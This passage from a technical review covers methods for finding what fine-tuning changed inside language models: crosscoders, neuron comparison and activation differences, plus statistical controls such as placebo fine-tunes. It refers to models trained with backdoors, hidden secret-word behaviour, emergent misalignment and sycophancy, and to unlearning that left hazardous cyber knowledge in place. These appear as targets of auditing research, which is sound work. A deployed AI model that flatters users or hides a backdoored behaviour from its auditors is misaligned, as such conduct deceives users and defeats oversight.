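Testing a list of named concepts can only reveal changes in those concepts. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) examined a copy of Qwen 2.5 7B that had acquired a preference from training on sequences of numbers. One of the features that most strongly affected the model's answers was active on text about cats. An auditor who knew only that the model was trained on numbers would have had no reason to test for cats.

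Commercial models have also changed in unexpected ways. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that turned out to be overly sycophantic. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) suggest in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* that comparing the internal features of the old and new versions could have exposed the problem before release, though nobody has tested this. Anthropic compares the approach to the tools programmers use to review only the 50 lines that changed in a million-line program.

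With discovery methods, the researcher finds what differs between the two checkpoints before trying to name it, which reverses the usual order.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder reconstructs each activation $h$ in two steps. An encoder computes how active each feature in the dictionary is. A decoder then multiplies each feature's activation by that feature's vector and adds up the results:

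$$z=\text{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(h-b_{\text{dec}})+b_{\text{enc}}\big),\qquad \hat h=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b_{\text{dec}} .$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, which leaves most features inactive. In the classic version, training minimises

$$\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_j z_j .$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, called an L1 penalty, is proportional to the total feature activation. Suppose the dictionary contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), all of length 1, and the activation is (3, 4). The first two vectors can reconstruct it with feature activations of 3 and 4, which total 7. The third can reconstruct it alone with a feature activation of 5. The penalty therefore favours the single feature, which researchers hope will correspond to a single concept.

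The easiest way to compare two checkpoints is to run both through one dictionary and look for features that have become more or less active. But a dictionary trained on the reference model may have no feature for a concept that is new in the tuned model. In an early attempt to solve this, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic trained a dictionary on a model before fine-tuning, continued training it on the tuned model, and tracked how its features moved.

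### Crosscoders

The crosscoder, which Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024, learns one dictionary from both models at once. On a given input, each feature $j$ has one activation $f_j$ that both models share, but it has a separate decoder vector for each model:

$$\hat h^{\text{ref}}=\sum_j f_j\,d_j^{\text{ref}}+b^{\text{ref}},\qquad \hat h^{\text{tuned}}=\sum_j f_j\,d_j^{\text{tuned}}+b^{\text{tuned}} .$$

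The original version minimises the two reconstruction errors plus an L1 penalty on both vectors:

$$\lVert h^{\text{ref}}-\hat h^{\text{ref}}\rVert^2+\lVert h^{\text{tuned}}-\hat h^{\text{tuned}}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_j f_j\big(\lVert d_j^{\text{ref}}\rVert+\lVert d_j^{\text{tuned}}\rVert\big).$$

If a feature helps to reconstruct only the tuned model's activations, its reference vector should shrink to nothing. Researchers therefore compare the lengths of the two vectors:

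$$\Delta_j=\frac12\left(1+\frac{\lVert d_j^{\text{tuned}}\rVert-\lVert d_j^{\text{ref}}\rVert}{\max\big(\lVert d_j^{\text{tuned}}\rVert,\lVert d_j^{\text{ref}}\rVert\big)}\right).$$

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, call a feature reference-only if this score is at most 0.1, shared if it is between 0.4 and 0.6, and tuned-only if it is at least 0.9. (Their own terms are "base-only" and "chat-only".) Four invented features show how the score works:

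| Feature | Reference length | Tuned length | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 1.10 | 0.545 | shared |
| B | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.75 | none |
| C | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.975 | tuned-only |
| D | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.025 | reference-only |

Feature A scores above 0.5 only because its tuned vector is 10 per cent longer. Minder and colleagues saw a similar shift among the shared features of Gemma 2 2B, caused by the chat version's generally larger activations.

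### Shrinkage and decoupling

A tuned-only label can be wrong. Minder and colleagues identified two ways in which the L1 penalty produces false ones.

Complete shrinkage happens when a concept is weaker in the reference model than in the tuned model. Suppose the concept contributes a vector of length 1 to the tuned activations and 0.3 to the reference activations, its feature has an activation of 1 whenever the concept is present, and $\lambda$ is 0.6. If the true contribution has length $c$, the best decoder length $b$ minimises $(c-b)^2+0.6\,b$, which gives $b=c-0.3$, or zero if that is negative. The tuned vector therefore has length 0.7 and the reference vector has length 0, giving a score of 1. The true lengths would give 0.85, which is below the cutoff for a tuned-only feature.

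Latent decoupling (a latent is a dictionary feature) can happen even when a concept is equally strong in both models. A shared feature with an activation of 1 and two decoder vectors of length 1 has a penalty of 2. A tuned-only and a reference-only feature, each with an activation of 1 and one decoder vector of length 1, have the same total penalty. The penalty therefore doesn't favor the shared feature, and the crosscoder may report one concept as two differences between the models. Minder and colleagues found such pairs with a cosine similarity of 1. The reference model's version of the concept can also be spread over several other features.

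To detect both errors, they developed a test called Latent Scaling. It takes a supposedly tuned-only feature and finds the multiple of its contribution that best fits the reference model's activations:

$$\beta_j^{\text{ref}}=\arg\min_\beta\sum_i\big\lVert \beta f_j(x_i)\,d_j^{\text{tuned}}-h^{\text{ref}}(x_i)\big\rVert^2 .$$

They fit $\beta_j^{\text{tuned}}$ in the same way and divide the reference model's multiple by it. If the best multiples are 0.72 for the reference model and 0.9 for the tuned model, the ratio is 0.8, so the concept is almost as strong in the reference model. A feature specific to the tuned model should have a ratio near zero.

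Complete shrinkage and decoupling can be told apart by repeating the fit on the part of the activations that the crosscoder reconstructed and on the part it missed, the reconstruction error. After complete shrinkage, the concept is still in the reconstruction error, so the ratio is high there. After decoupling, other features have already reconstructed the concept, so the ratio is high for the reconstruction. Minder and colleagues accepted a feature as specific to the tuned model if the error ratio was below 0.2 and the reconstruction ratio was below 0.5.

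They applied this test to the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B at layer 13, the middle of the model. Most of the L1 crosscoder's 3,176 features that looked tuned-only failed the test. Their reconstruction ratios overlapped heavily with those of shared features, and some error ratios reached about 0.5.

The remedy was to replace the L1 penalty with BatchTopK, a rule that keeps only the strongest feature activations in each batch of inputs. In this experiment about 100 features were active at a time, as in the L1 crosscoder. BatchTopK doesn't penalize a decoder vector's length, so it doesn't push small vectors to zero. It also discourages duplicates, because two duplicate features take up two of the limited places for active features, while one shared feature would take up one. Under this rule the tuned-only features had error ratios near zero, and their reconstruction ratios didn't overlap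 with those of shared features. The comparison of vector lengths also became informative, correlating with the two ratios at 0.73 and 0.87. Minder and colleagues saw similar effects in Llama 3 chat models and in models fine-tuned with reinforcement learning for reasoning and medicine.

They then tested whether the features affected the output. They added selected features to the base model's activations, passed the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and compared the resulting predictions with the chat model's own. They measured the difference with KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. Over nine tokens near the start of each answer, the higher-scoring half of the BatchTopK features reduced the divergence by 50 per cent, while the other half reduced it by 6 per cent. In the L1 crosscoder, the higher-scoring features did no better than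 the lower-scoring ones.

Many of the surviving features were easy to interpret. One was strongly active on "When were you scared?" and much less on "When are people scared?", so it seems to concern questions about the model itself. Another was active when the user stated something false. A third was active on a remark about disliking French people but not on a request to build a bomb, although both might lead to a refusal. A single refusal direction, the kind researchers use for named concepts, would not separate these triggers.

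A tuned-only feature may represent a direction that existed before fine-tuning. The two models share a single activation for each feature. If fine-tuning makes an existing direction active on inputs where it used to be inactive, the feature doesn't help reconstruct the reference model's activations on those inputs, and the crosscoder may label it tuned-only. Minder and colleagues say that their method can't distinguish this case from one in which training created the direction. The distinction matters because the backtracking direction, for example, already existed in the base model before reasoning training put it to use.

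### Reserving capacity for differences

Ordinary crosscoders also tend to miss the small changes that narrow fine-tuning produces. Suppose a shared feature adds a vector of length 10 to half of all tokens, while a new feature adds a vector of length 1 to one token in 1,000. Leaving out the shared feature raises the average squared error by 50, and leaving out the new one raises it by 0.001. Because only a limited number of features can be active at once, training will use nearly all of them to represent what the models have in common.

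In a 2025 update from Anthropic, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues reported that features found in only one model tended to be active on many inputs and to mix unrelated concepts, which made them hard to interpret. Their toy-model experiments suggested that competition for a limited number of features was the cause, though they presented the results as preliminary.

Delta-Crosscoder, the method of Kassem and colleagues, reserves capacity for differences. It makes 20 per cent of the dictionary shared and sets aside the other 80 per cent for features that may differ, with a smaller number of them active at once. It also adds a term that rewards predicting the difference between the two models' activations:

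$$\mathcal L_\Delta=\left\lVert\,(h^{\text{tuned}}-h^{\text{ref}})-(W^{\text{tuned}}-W^{\text{ref}})\begin{pmatrix}0\\ z_\Delta\end{pmatrix}\right\rVert^2 .$$

Here $W^{\text{tuned}}$ and $W^{\text{ref}}$ hold the two sets of decoder vectors, and $z_\Delta$ holds the activations of the non-shared features. The zero removes the shared features from the prediction, so only the non-shared features can explain a difference.

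Kassem and colleagues made differences between the models easier to detect by choosing text on which the models were likely to differ. They took 200,000 general prompts, had the reference model answer half and the tuned model answer the other half, and ran both models on every resulting text. Each comparison therefore used identical text, and the texts included the kind of answers that fine-tuning encourages. These texts made up about 20 million of the roughly 200 million training tokens.

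Kassem and colleagues tested the method on ten models that researchers had deliberately modified. Some had learned false facts, and one had learned to hint at a secret word without revealing it. Others showed emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as risky financial advice, makes a model behave badly in other areas too. The last was the model that had learned a preference from numbers. For each model, they steered with the three non-shared features whose relative lengths were most extreme. They report finding features that affected the trained behaviour in all ten models, while earlier crosscoders failed to find features with comparable effects.

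The method worked about as well without the fine-tuning data, which an outside auditor would rarely have. However, part of the evaluation tested whether a feature's most activating texts matched the behaviour the model had been trained to show. An auditor who doesn't know that behaviour has a harder task, because they would have to come up with the right hypothesis from the same three features.

### Comparing unrelated models

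A crosscoder has a separate encoder and decoder for each model, so it can also compare models from separate pretraining runs, whose activations don't share coordinates and can even differ in width. Jiralerspong and Bricken were the first to apply crosscoders to models with different architectures. The models also split text into tokens differently, so the researchers had to match corresponding stretches of text before training the crosscoder.

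Their version divides the dictionary into features for model A, features for model B and shared features. Each feature that belongs to one model has a decoder vector of exactly zero for the other, so A's features cannot help to reconstruct B's activations. In an ordinary crosscoder, even for the 500 features most specific to Llama, the Qwen decoder vectors made up an average of 11 per cent of the combined decoder length.

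Jiralerspong and Bricken first tested this design on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one of the two simulated models. The divided crosscoder found more of these 102 than an ordinary one did, especially when the dictionary was too small for all the concepts. It also usually produced more false positives. Some were shared concepts that it wrongly assigned to one model, and others matched no real concept. The researchers consider this tradeoff worthwhile for a safety audit, where overlooking a dangerous feature is worse than checking a harmless one. But false positives inflate the count when the goal is to measure how much two models differ.

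They then compared Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with Qwen3 8B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model based on Qwen3 8B. The divided crosscoder found a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in both Qwen3 8B and the DeepSeek model, one for American exceptionalism in Llama, and one for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text in GPT-OSS. On the Llama and Qwen pair, an ordinary crosscoder found only one broad version of the Communist Party feature.

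No one knows the true list of differences between real models, so Jiralerspong and Bricken devised another check. They fitted a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, used it to transfer each feature, and steered both models with that feature. Another language model then rated how similar the effects were. Features from the divided crosscoder failed to transfer more often, as expected if they were specific to one model. The check doesn't rely on the crosscoder's own dictionary, but it covered only features that were already interpretable and had clear steering effects, so it doesn't show how many of the remaining features were false positives.

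### Does LoRA add features that an old dictionary lacks?

Prasanth K (2026), in *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters*, argues that a dictionary trained on the original model can't describe every change LoRA makes. If it could, auditors could reuse it instead of training a new one. The study trained four LoRA adapters for Gemma 2 9B, with ranks from 4 to 32, on the same 10,000 instruction examples. It subtracted the original model's activations from the adapted model's and passed the differences through the Gemma Scope autoencoders for the original model.

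The reconstructions were always worse than predicting zero, with errors between 1.13 and 2.46 times the length of the differences. New sparse autoencoders trained on the differences had errors of 0.34 to 0.65 on fresh examples.

This test is unfair to the old dictionary. The Gemma Scope autoencoders learned to reconstruct whole activations and add an offset suited to them, and a difference between two activations is a very different input. A better test would encode each model's activation separately and compare the results. *Gemma Scope* reports that a base model's dictionaries worked almost as well on the tuned model's whole activations as the tuned model's own dictionaries did.

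The study's geometric evidence is also weaker than it appears. For each new feature, Prasanth K found the most similar of the 16,384 features in the old dictionary. These highest similarities averaged 0.071, which is close to the average of about 0.067 expected for the highest of 16,384 random similarities in a space of 3,584 dimensions. The paper instead compares 0.071 with about 0, the expected similarity of a single random pair. It also reports an average angle of 74 degrees between 256-dimensional subspaces taken from the two dictionaries, but two random subspaces of that size would average about 77 degrees.

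The two dictionaries are therefore about as unrelated as random ones. LoRA might have introduced new directions, but separately trained dictionaries might also differ this much when the model hasn't changed. To tell which explanation is right, the study would need to compare two dictionaries trained on the same base activations, and Prasanth K acknowledges that it doesn't. The study also used only one random seed. The adapted models gave the same answers as the original on the test prompts, so the results don't show that an auditor using the old dictionary would miss a change in behaviour.

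### Comparing individual neurons

One way to avoid the uncertainty of a learned dictionary is to compare the model's own neurons. The feed-forward step in each layer contains thousands of neurons, each of which multiplies a fixed output vector by its activation and adds the result to the residual stream. Fine-tuning starts from the reference model's weights, so each neuron in the tuned model has an obvious counterpart at the same position in the reference model. Comparing them requires no extra training and no choice of dictionary size or seed.

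Neurons also generally avoid the residual stream's rotation problem, because the model applies a nonlinear function to each one separately. Reordering the neurons would still hide which ones match across models, but it would leave each neuron intact.

Researchers had largely stopped using neurons to interpret models because a single neuron is often active on unrelated inputs. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), by Shone and Dunlap of Anthropic, argues that this matters less if you look at what a neuron adds to the output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct is active on a question about the password cracker John the Ripper and on one about the author of the fourth Gospel, and it adds "John" both times. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*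 (2026), by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire, also concludes that neurons are sparse and that short descriptions can capture what they do.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared each neuron in several fine-tuned models with its earlier version. The models had emergent misalignment, preferences learned from unrelated data, or backdoors (behaviours that appear only after a particular trigger). The comparison helped an auditor find these hidden behaviours. They conclude that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in pretraining. This is another reason to be careful about calling a tuned-only feature new.

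They also studied public models whose developers had tried to make them forget hazardous knowledge about cyberattacks. According to Infobae's *Anthropic halló que 14 de 23 modelos de IA conservan conocimiento* (2026), 14 of the 23 models still ranked the correct answer first on most of the questions the original model had answered correctly, although their scores on the standard test had fallen. In some of them, restoring a small group of altered neurons recovered the lost answers, while restoring random neurons had almost no effect. The altered neurons helped explain how training had lowered the scores without removing the knowledge.

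Describing every neuron might not fully account for a change. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is concerned that a neuron with an innocent meaning could contribute to something harmful when combined with others. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. If fine-tuning changes a concept by slightly adjusting a thousand neurons, a ranking of the most altered neurons might not reveal the change.

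### Reading the average difference

The simplest discovery method, which needs no dictionary, is to subtract the reference model's activations from the tuned model's on ordinary text, average the differences, and try to interpret the resulting vector. Multiplying the vector by the unembedding matrix gives a list of the words it makes more likely. Adding it to a model's activations shows what kind of text it produces.

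Averaging works when training has shifted most inputs in the same way. If two prompts move by (1, 2) and (−1, 2), the average is (0, 2), which keeps the common shift and removes the rest. But averaging can also hide a change, because opposite shifts cancel. In the four-prompt example with a CKA score of 0.9999, prompt 3 moved by (0, −1) and prompt 4 by (0, 1), so the average difference is zero even though training removed the concept's direction.

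Kassem and colleagues report that Delta-Crosscoder only matched the average-difference method of *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* on their test models. They see it as an advantage that Delta-Crosscoder doesn't need an AI agent to investigate the difference. Still, training a crosscoder on 200 million tokens is hard to justify if subtracting and averaging activations works equally well.

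How well both methods work depends heavily on which models they are tested on. When nearly every training example concerns the same false fact or secret word, a constant shift towards that subject helps with all of them. Ordinary post-training covers thousands of subjects and several kinds of behaviour at once, so its changes are less likely to produce one constant shift. The average-difference method did not beat its baseline on base and chat models, which fits this explanation. Success on narrow fine-tunes is therefore weak evidence that a method would find an unexpected side effect of a commercial update.

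The crosscoder study by Minder and colleagues is more relevant because it examined real chat training, but it also shows how much a dictionary can miss. Using all the crosscoder's features closed 78 per cent of the gap between the two models' predictions near the start of an answer, but only 59 per cent over whole answers. Over whole answers, the part of the activations it failed to reconstruct was at least as informative as the part it captured. About 40 per cent of the tuned-only features were mainly active on chat-template tokens. Replacing the base model's activations with the chat model's at those tokens alone closed as much of the gap as using the more chat-specific half of the features.

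### Counts, sizes and labels

Discovery methods produce different kinds of measurement, and each depends on the researcher's choices:

| Method | What it gives | Choices that affect it |
|---|---|---|
| Crosscoder | Number of tuned-only features and their relative lengths | Sparsity rule, dictionary size, cutoffs |
| Crosscoder with reserved features | A set of candidate differences | Share of the dictionary reserved for them |
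| Sparse autoencoder on differences | Reconstruction error and similarity to an older dictionary | Training data, seed, baseline for chance |
| Neuron comparison | Change in each neuron's activation and output vector | Input text, threshold for a notable change |
| Average difference | One vector, its length and the words it favours | Input text, token positions |

Counts of tuned-only features are the least reliable evidence of how much a model changed. Minder and colleagues trained two crosscoders on the same models, layer and data, with the same number of active features. The L1 version had far more features that looked tuned-only because of its penalty. In Delta-Crosscoder, 80 per cent of the features are non-shared because the researchers chose that share, so it doesn't measure how much the model changed. One feature also doesn't always correspond to one concept, since a dictionary can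 contain several features for different triggers of refusal.

Relative decoder lengths can only be compared if they were calculated with the same formula. Kassem and colleagues, like Jiralerspong and Bricken, divide one decoder length by the sum of both. If the length is 1 in the tuned model and 0.2 in the reference model, their formula gives a tuned share of 0.83, while Minder and colleagues' formula gives 0.9.

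Evidence on dictionary size is limited but encouraging. Delta-Crosscoder performed about as well with 32 features per activation dimension as with 5. This shows that the main features were still there, though their number or lengths may have changed. Minder and colleagues leave the effects of dictionary size and sparsity as an open question.

Much less is known about the effect of random seeds. Jiralerspong and Bricken averaged results over five seeds on artificial data, but that doesn't show whether five crosscoders trained on the same pair of real models would find the same differences. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* reports that teams mapping the same model's features got different results. It also describes features whose labels were too neat, such as one for "God" that was active on vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text. Until researchers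 have measured how much results vary between seeds, a feature should count as a finding only if it reappears with several seeds and its label predicts its activation on new text.

The share of the prediction gap that a dictionary closes is more stable than its list of tuned-only features. Minder and colleagues' two crosscoders identified different features as tuned-only, but they closed almost exactly the same share of the gap when all their features were used. This share measures how much of the change the dictionary captured, so it should accompany any list of changed features.

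## Separating a real change from noise and routine drift

Suppose a concept's separation ratio is 1.25 after fine-tuning. Another set of 200 prompts might have given 1.10, the same training with another random seed might have given 1.05, and equally long training on unrelated text might also have given 1.25. To attribute the change to the training data, a researcher therefore has to check, in order, that it is larger than sampling error, larger than the variation between seeds, and larger than the change that any training of that length produces. More prompts reduce only the sampling error, so the other two checks require more training runs.

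*Statistical inference on representational geometries*, a paper on brain recordings, distinguishes between generalising to new measurements, new subjects and new conditions. For language models, new subjects correspond to new training runs, and new conditions correspond to new prompts. New measurements are hardly a problem, because the same prompt gives almost the same activations every time. The near-zero difference that *MENTIS* found between a model and itself rules out only measurement noise.

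### Resampling the prompts

The bootstrap estimates sampling error from the prompts the researcher already has. A researcher with 200 prompts draws 200 of them at random with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and recalculates the measure. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95 per cent of the results form a confidence interval. *MENTIS* used 2,000 repetitions, and Ciaperoni and colleagues used 10,000. Each time, the researcher has to use the same draw for both checkpoints and keep the two halves of a contrastive pair together.

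This procedure treats prompts as independent, which they often aren't. Suppose 200 prompts come from 20 templates, 10 from each, and results within a template have a correlation of 0.5. The variance of the average is then $1+9\times0.5=5.5$ times what the bootstrap assumes, so the 200 prompts estimate the average only as precisely as about 36 independent ones would. Resampling whole templates instead of single prompts corrects this. *MENTIS* acknowledges that its prompts share templates and wording, so its p-values, some below $10^{-33}$, are too small by an unknown amount.

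Noise makes measured distances too long. If activations have 4,096 entries, each with a standard deviation of 1 within a group, and each group has 100 examples, the error in the difference of means has a length of about 9. Since this error is nearly at right angles to the true difference, a true separation of 10 measures about 13.5, and one of 12.5 measures about 15.4. The measured ratio is therefore 1.14 when the true ratio is 1.25. Bootstrapping doesn't remove this bias, because every resample comes from the same noisy data. A better estimate comes from splitting each group in half, calculating the difference of means for each half, and taking the dot product of the two differences. Their errors are independent, so on average the result equals the true squared separation.

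### Shuffling the labels

A permutation test compares the result with what chance alone would produce. To test whether a model separates a concept at all, the researcher shuffles the positive and negative labels many times and recalculates the separation. If $b$ of $K$ shuffles give a value at least as large as the real one, then

$$p=\frac{1+b}{K+1}.$$

If four of 999 shuffles match or beat the real value, $p = (4 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.005$. Adding 1 to both counts includes the real arrangement among the possible ones, so $p$ can never be zero.

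What a permutation test can show depends on what it shuffles. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shuffles which input in one model is paired with which input in the other, to test whether the two models' representations are related at all. A tuned model and its reference will almost always pass this test, so passing doesn't show whether training changed the representation.

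For an average change, a sign-flip test is more useful. The researcher calculates each prompt's projection shift, repeatedly flips the signs of the shifts at random, and checks how often the resulting average is at least as far from zero as the real one. *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream* applies the same idea to brain recordings, with 10,000 rounds of flipping. Because the test relies on an average, it can't detect opposite shifts that cancel out.

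Permutations also have to account for groups of related samples. Gröger and colleagues warn that their guarantees fail when samples are clustered. *The Platonic Brain* (2026), which analyses recordings cut into successive time windows, shifts the whole sequence instead of shuffling individual windows. For prompts built from templates, the equivalent is to flip the signs for all prompts from the same template together.

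### CKA with too few prompts

CKA is too high in small samples, even for unrelated data. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give a formula for random matrices. When both have $d$ columns and $n$ rows, it simplifies to

$$\text{CKA}\approx\frac{d}{d+n+1}.$$

For activations with 4,096 entries, two sets of pure noise would score as follows:

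| Prompts | CKA of unrelated noise |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.99 |
| 200 | 0.95 |
| 1,000 | 0.80 |
| 10,000 | 0.29 |

Real activations vary mainly along far fewer directions, so their baseline is lower but rarely negligible. The bias comes from the diagonal of the tables of dot products. Each diagonal entry is an activation's dot product with itself, which is positive in both models whatever the relationship between them. In comparisons of checkpoints, this bias usually makes the change look too small.

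The debiased version sets the diagonals to zero and adjusts the centring to match. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, give the corrected form of the numerator. Let $k_{ij}$ and $l_{ij}$ be the entries of the two uncentred tables, with zeros on the diagonals, and let $r_i$ and $s_i$ be the sums of their rows. The corrected numerator is then

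$$\frac{1}{n(n-3)}\left[\sum_{i,j}k_{ij}\,l_{ij}-\frac{2}{n-2}\sum_i r_i s_i+\frac{\big(\sum_i r_i\big)\big(\sum_i s_i\big)}{(n-1)(n-2)}\right].$$

The two terms under the square root in the denominator need the same correction. Because the score is a ratio, a small bias remains.

Murphy and colleagues tested ordinary and debiased CKA by comparing image-recognition networks with brain recordings of people looking at the same images. Shuffling the order of the images should destroy any match between the two. After shuffling, ordinary CKA fell only slightly for one type of brain recording and not at all for the other, while debiased CKA correctly gave zero.

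The bias has affected published conclusions. Earlier work reported that language and vision models become more alike as they become more capable. Gröger and colleagues repeated the analysis on 204 pairs of models with 1,024 inputs. After they corrected for chance, the correlation between CKA and the language models' capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for a measure based on nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85.

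Chun and colleagues show that storing only a sample of each activation's entries creates an error in the other direction, making debiased CKA too low. If the activations vary along about 100 directions and the researcher keeps a different random 500 entries from each model, two perfectly matched representations would score about 0.83. Researchers can avoid this by keeping every entry, or by keeping the same entries for a tuned model and its direct reference.

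### The noise ceiling on a cosine

Two estimates of the same direction never match exactly, so a cosine below 1 isn't evidence that training rotated the direction. The noise ceiling is the highest cosine one could expect if the direction hadn't changed.

Suppose two independent sets of prompts give estimates of a model's refusal direction with a cosine of 0.81. Each estimate then has a cosine of about $\sqrt{0.81}=0.9$ with the true direction. If the tuned model's estimates are equally reliable, the ceiling for a comparison between the models is $0.9\times0.9=0.81$. An observed cosine of 0.72 corresponds to a true one of about

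$$\frac{0.72}{\sqrt{0.81\times0.81}}\approx0.89 .$$

The angle between the directions falls from 44 degrees to 27, so much of the apparent rotation was noise.

Researchers often have only one set of prompts and split it in half. *Temporal dynamics of visual representations in the infant brain* splits participants instead, averaging over 100 random splits. Estimates from half the data are noisier than estimates from the full set, and the Spearman-Brown formula adjusts for this. If the halves agree at $r$, two full-sized sets would agree at about $2r/(1+r)$, so a split-half cosine of 0.68 corresponds to 0.81.

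The correction assumes that the two models' errors are independent, but they aren't when both models are given the same prompts. If the harmful requests in the sample are longer than the harmless ones, for example, length will shift both models' directions the same way. According to *Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error*, independent errors always weaken a correlation, but correlated errors can also strengthen it. If fine-tuning changes nothing, the same prompts give an observed cosine of 1, which the formula raises to 1.23, an impossible value for a cosine.

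With shared prompts, the example becomes

$$0.72=0.81\cos\theta+0.19\,\rho,$$

where $\rho$ is the cosine between the two models' errors. If $\rho$ is 0, the true cosine is 0.89. If $\rho$ is 1, it is 0.65, an angle of 49 degrees. The data could therefore fit a rotation of anything from 27 to 49 degrees. To narrow this down, the researcher can estimate the reference direction from one half of the prompts and the tuned direction from the other half, then swap the halves and average. The errors are then independent, and the correction is valid as long as it uses the agreement between halves of that size.

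### Other seeds

A random seed controls details such as the order of the training examples and the starting values of a LoRA adapter. Ding and colleagues found with their 100 copies of BERT that seeds can matter a great deal.

Seed replicates are repeated runs of the same training from the same reference model. If one run gives a separation ratio of 1.25 and four others give between 0.95 and 1.10, the 1.25 is specific to that run, not a dependable effect of the data. It may still matter to users of a released model, because they get that particular model. For them, a change is real once it exceeds sampling error. Seed replicates are needed to support a claim that the training data or method caused the change.

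Adding prompts can't make up for a lack of runs. A 95 per cent confidence interval for the average effect extends about 2.5 standard deviations to each side with three runs, 1.2 with five, and 0.7 with ten. These figures assume that results are normally distributed across seeds.

Ciaperoni and colleagues found that the layer-by-layer profiles of CKA divergence correlated at 0.99 across three seeds. That supports their claim about where the models differ, but a correlation doesn't measure how much they differ. Divergences of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.06 at three layers would correlate perfectly with divergences twice as large. Studies should also report the size of the divergence at each layer for every seed.

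Noise ceilings from brain research can be adapted to compare training runs with different seeds. *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations* computes a lower bound by correlating each participant's dissimilarity matrix with the average of the other participants' matrices, and an upper bound by correlating it with the average of all participants' matrices. With training runs in place of participants, these bounds show how much of the new arrangement of inputs is common to all seeds.

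### Placebo fine-tunes

Any further training shifts a model's activations, and different fine-tunes can share part of that shift, as the 24 copies of Qwen3-8B-Base did. A placebo fine-tune measures this routine drift. It starts from the same reference model and uses the same number of steps, learning rate and LoRA rank, but lacks the property under study.

*Form, Not Content?* (2026), a preregistered study of small models that repair code, gives a useful definition of a placebo. The placebo keeps the format and procedure that were fixed in advance, but either removes the relevant information about errors or pairs the errors with the wrong tasks. A placebo of unrelated text shows the effect of training in general. To isolate the property being studied, the placebo must match the subject and format, which is why Ciaperoni and colleagues compared harmful medical advice with correct medical advice.

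Controls can weaken a finding that looks strong without them. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) tried to stop a model from picking up a preference for owls during fine-tuning by restricting movement along an "owl direction" in its activations. The results are averages over three seeds:

| What training restricted | Drift along the owl direction | Preference for owls |
|---|---|---|
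| Nothing | 8.32 | 0.154 |
| The owl direction | 0.005 | 0.020 |
| A random direction at right angles to it | 3.85 | 0.130 |
| A direction from shuffled animal labels | 1.91 | 0.026 |

Much of the effect isn't specific to the owl direction, so the first two rows alone don't establish that this direction carries the preference. The direction from shuffled labels reduced the preference almost as much. With the random direction, drift fell by more than half, although the paper describes it as close to the drift in ordinary training. The shuffled labels may have left some trace of the owl direction, or the restriction may have hindered learning more generally.

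The number of placebo runs limits the strength of the statistical evidence. If the real run is no different from the placebos, each run is equally likely to show the largest change. With $m$ placebos, the smallest possible p-value is therefore

$$p_{\min}=\frac{1}{m+1}.$$

With five placebos, the smallest possible p-value is 1/6, or about 0.17, even if the real change is a hundred times larger than any placebo change. Reaching 0.05 requires at least 19 placebos, or 39 when testing for a change that is either unusually large or unusually small.

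Running 19 placebos is practical for a small model. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. On one GPU that sustains $4\times10^{14}$ operations a second, fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on 10 million tokens takes about 20 minutes, and 19 placebos take just over 6 hours. Post-training a 400-billion-parameter model on 10 billion tokens takes about 17,000 GPU-hours. Nineteen placebos would need about 317,000 more, or roughly $800,000 at $2.50 an hour. Reinforcement learning would need even more compute, because the model also generates its own attempts.

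Repeating the real training can reach significance with 6 runs instead of 20. With three real runs and three placebos, there are 20 ways to choose which three runs are the real ones, so $p$ is 1/20 if all three real runs show larger changes than all three placebos. This tests whether the training method has an effect, not whether one released model is unusual.

Researchers can also assume that placebo results follow a normal distribution. If five placebos give changes of 0.020, 0.022, 0.024, 0.026 and 0.028, a change in the real run would then be significant at the 5 per cent level if it exceeded about 0.031. Five runs are too few to check the assumption, so a change of 0.033 would still be doubtful. A change of 0.3 would be convincing, even though a rank test with five placebos cannot give a p-value below 1/6. A report should give every placebo result, not only a p-value.

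### Many concepts and many layers

Testing seven concepts at 32 layers means 224 tests. At a threshold of 0.05, about 11 would be significant even if training had changed nothing. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives about 0.0002. Holm's method is less strict but gives the same protection against any false positives. It compares the smallest of $m$ p-values with $0.05/m$, the next with $0.05/(m-1)$ and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. The Benjamini-Hochberg method instead limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results. It finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$th smallest p-value is at most $0.05k/m$, and counts the $k$ smallest p-values as significant.

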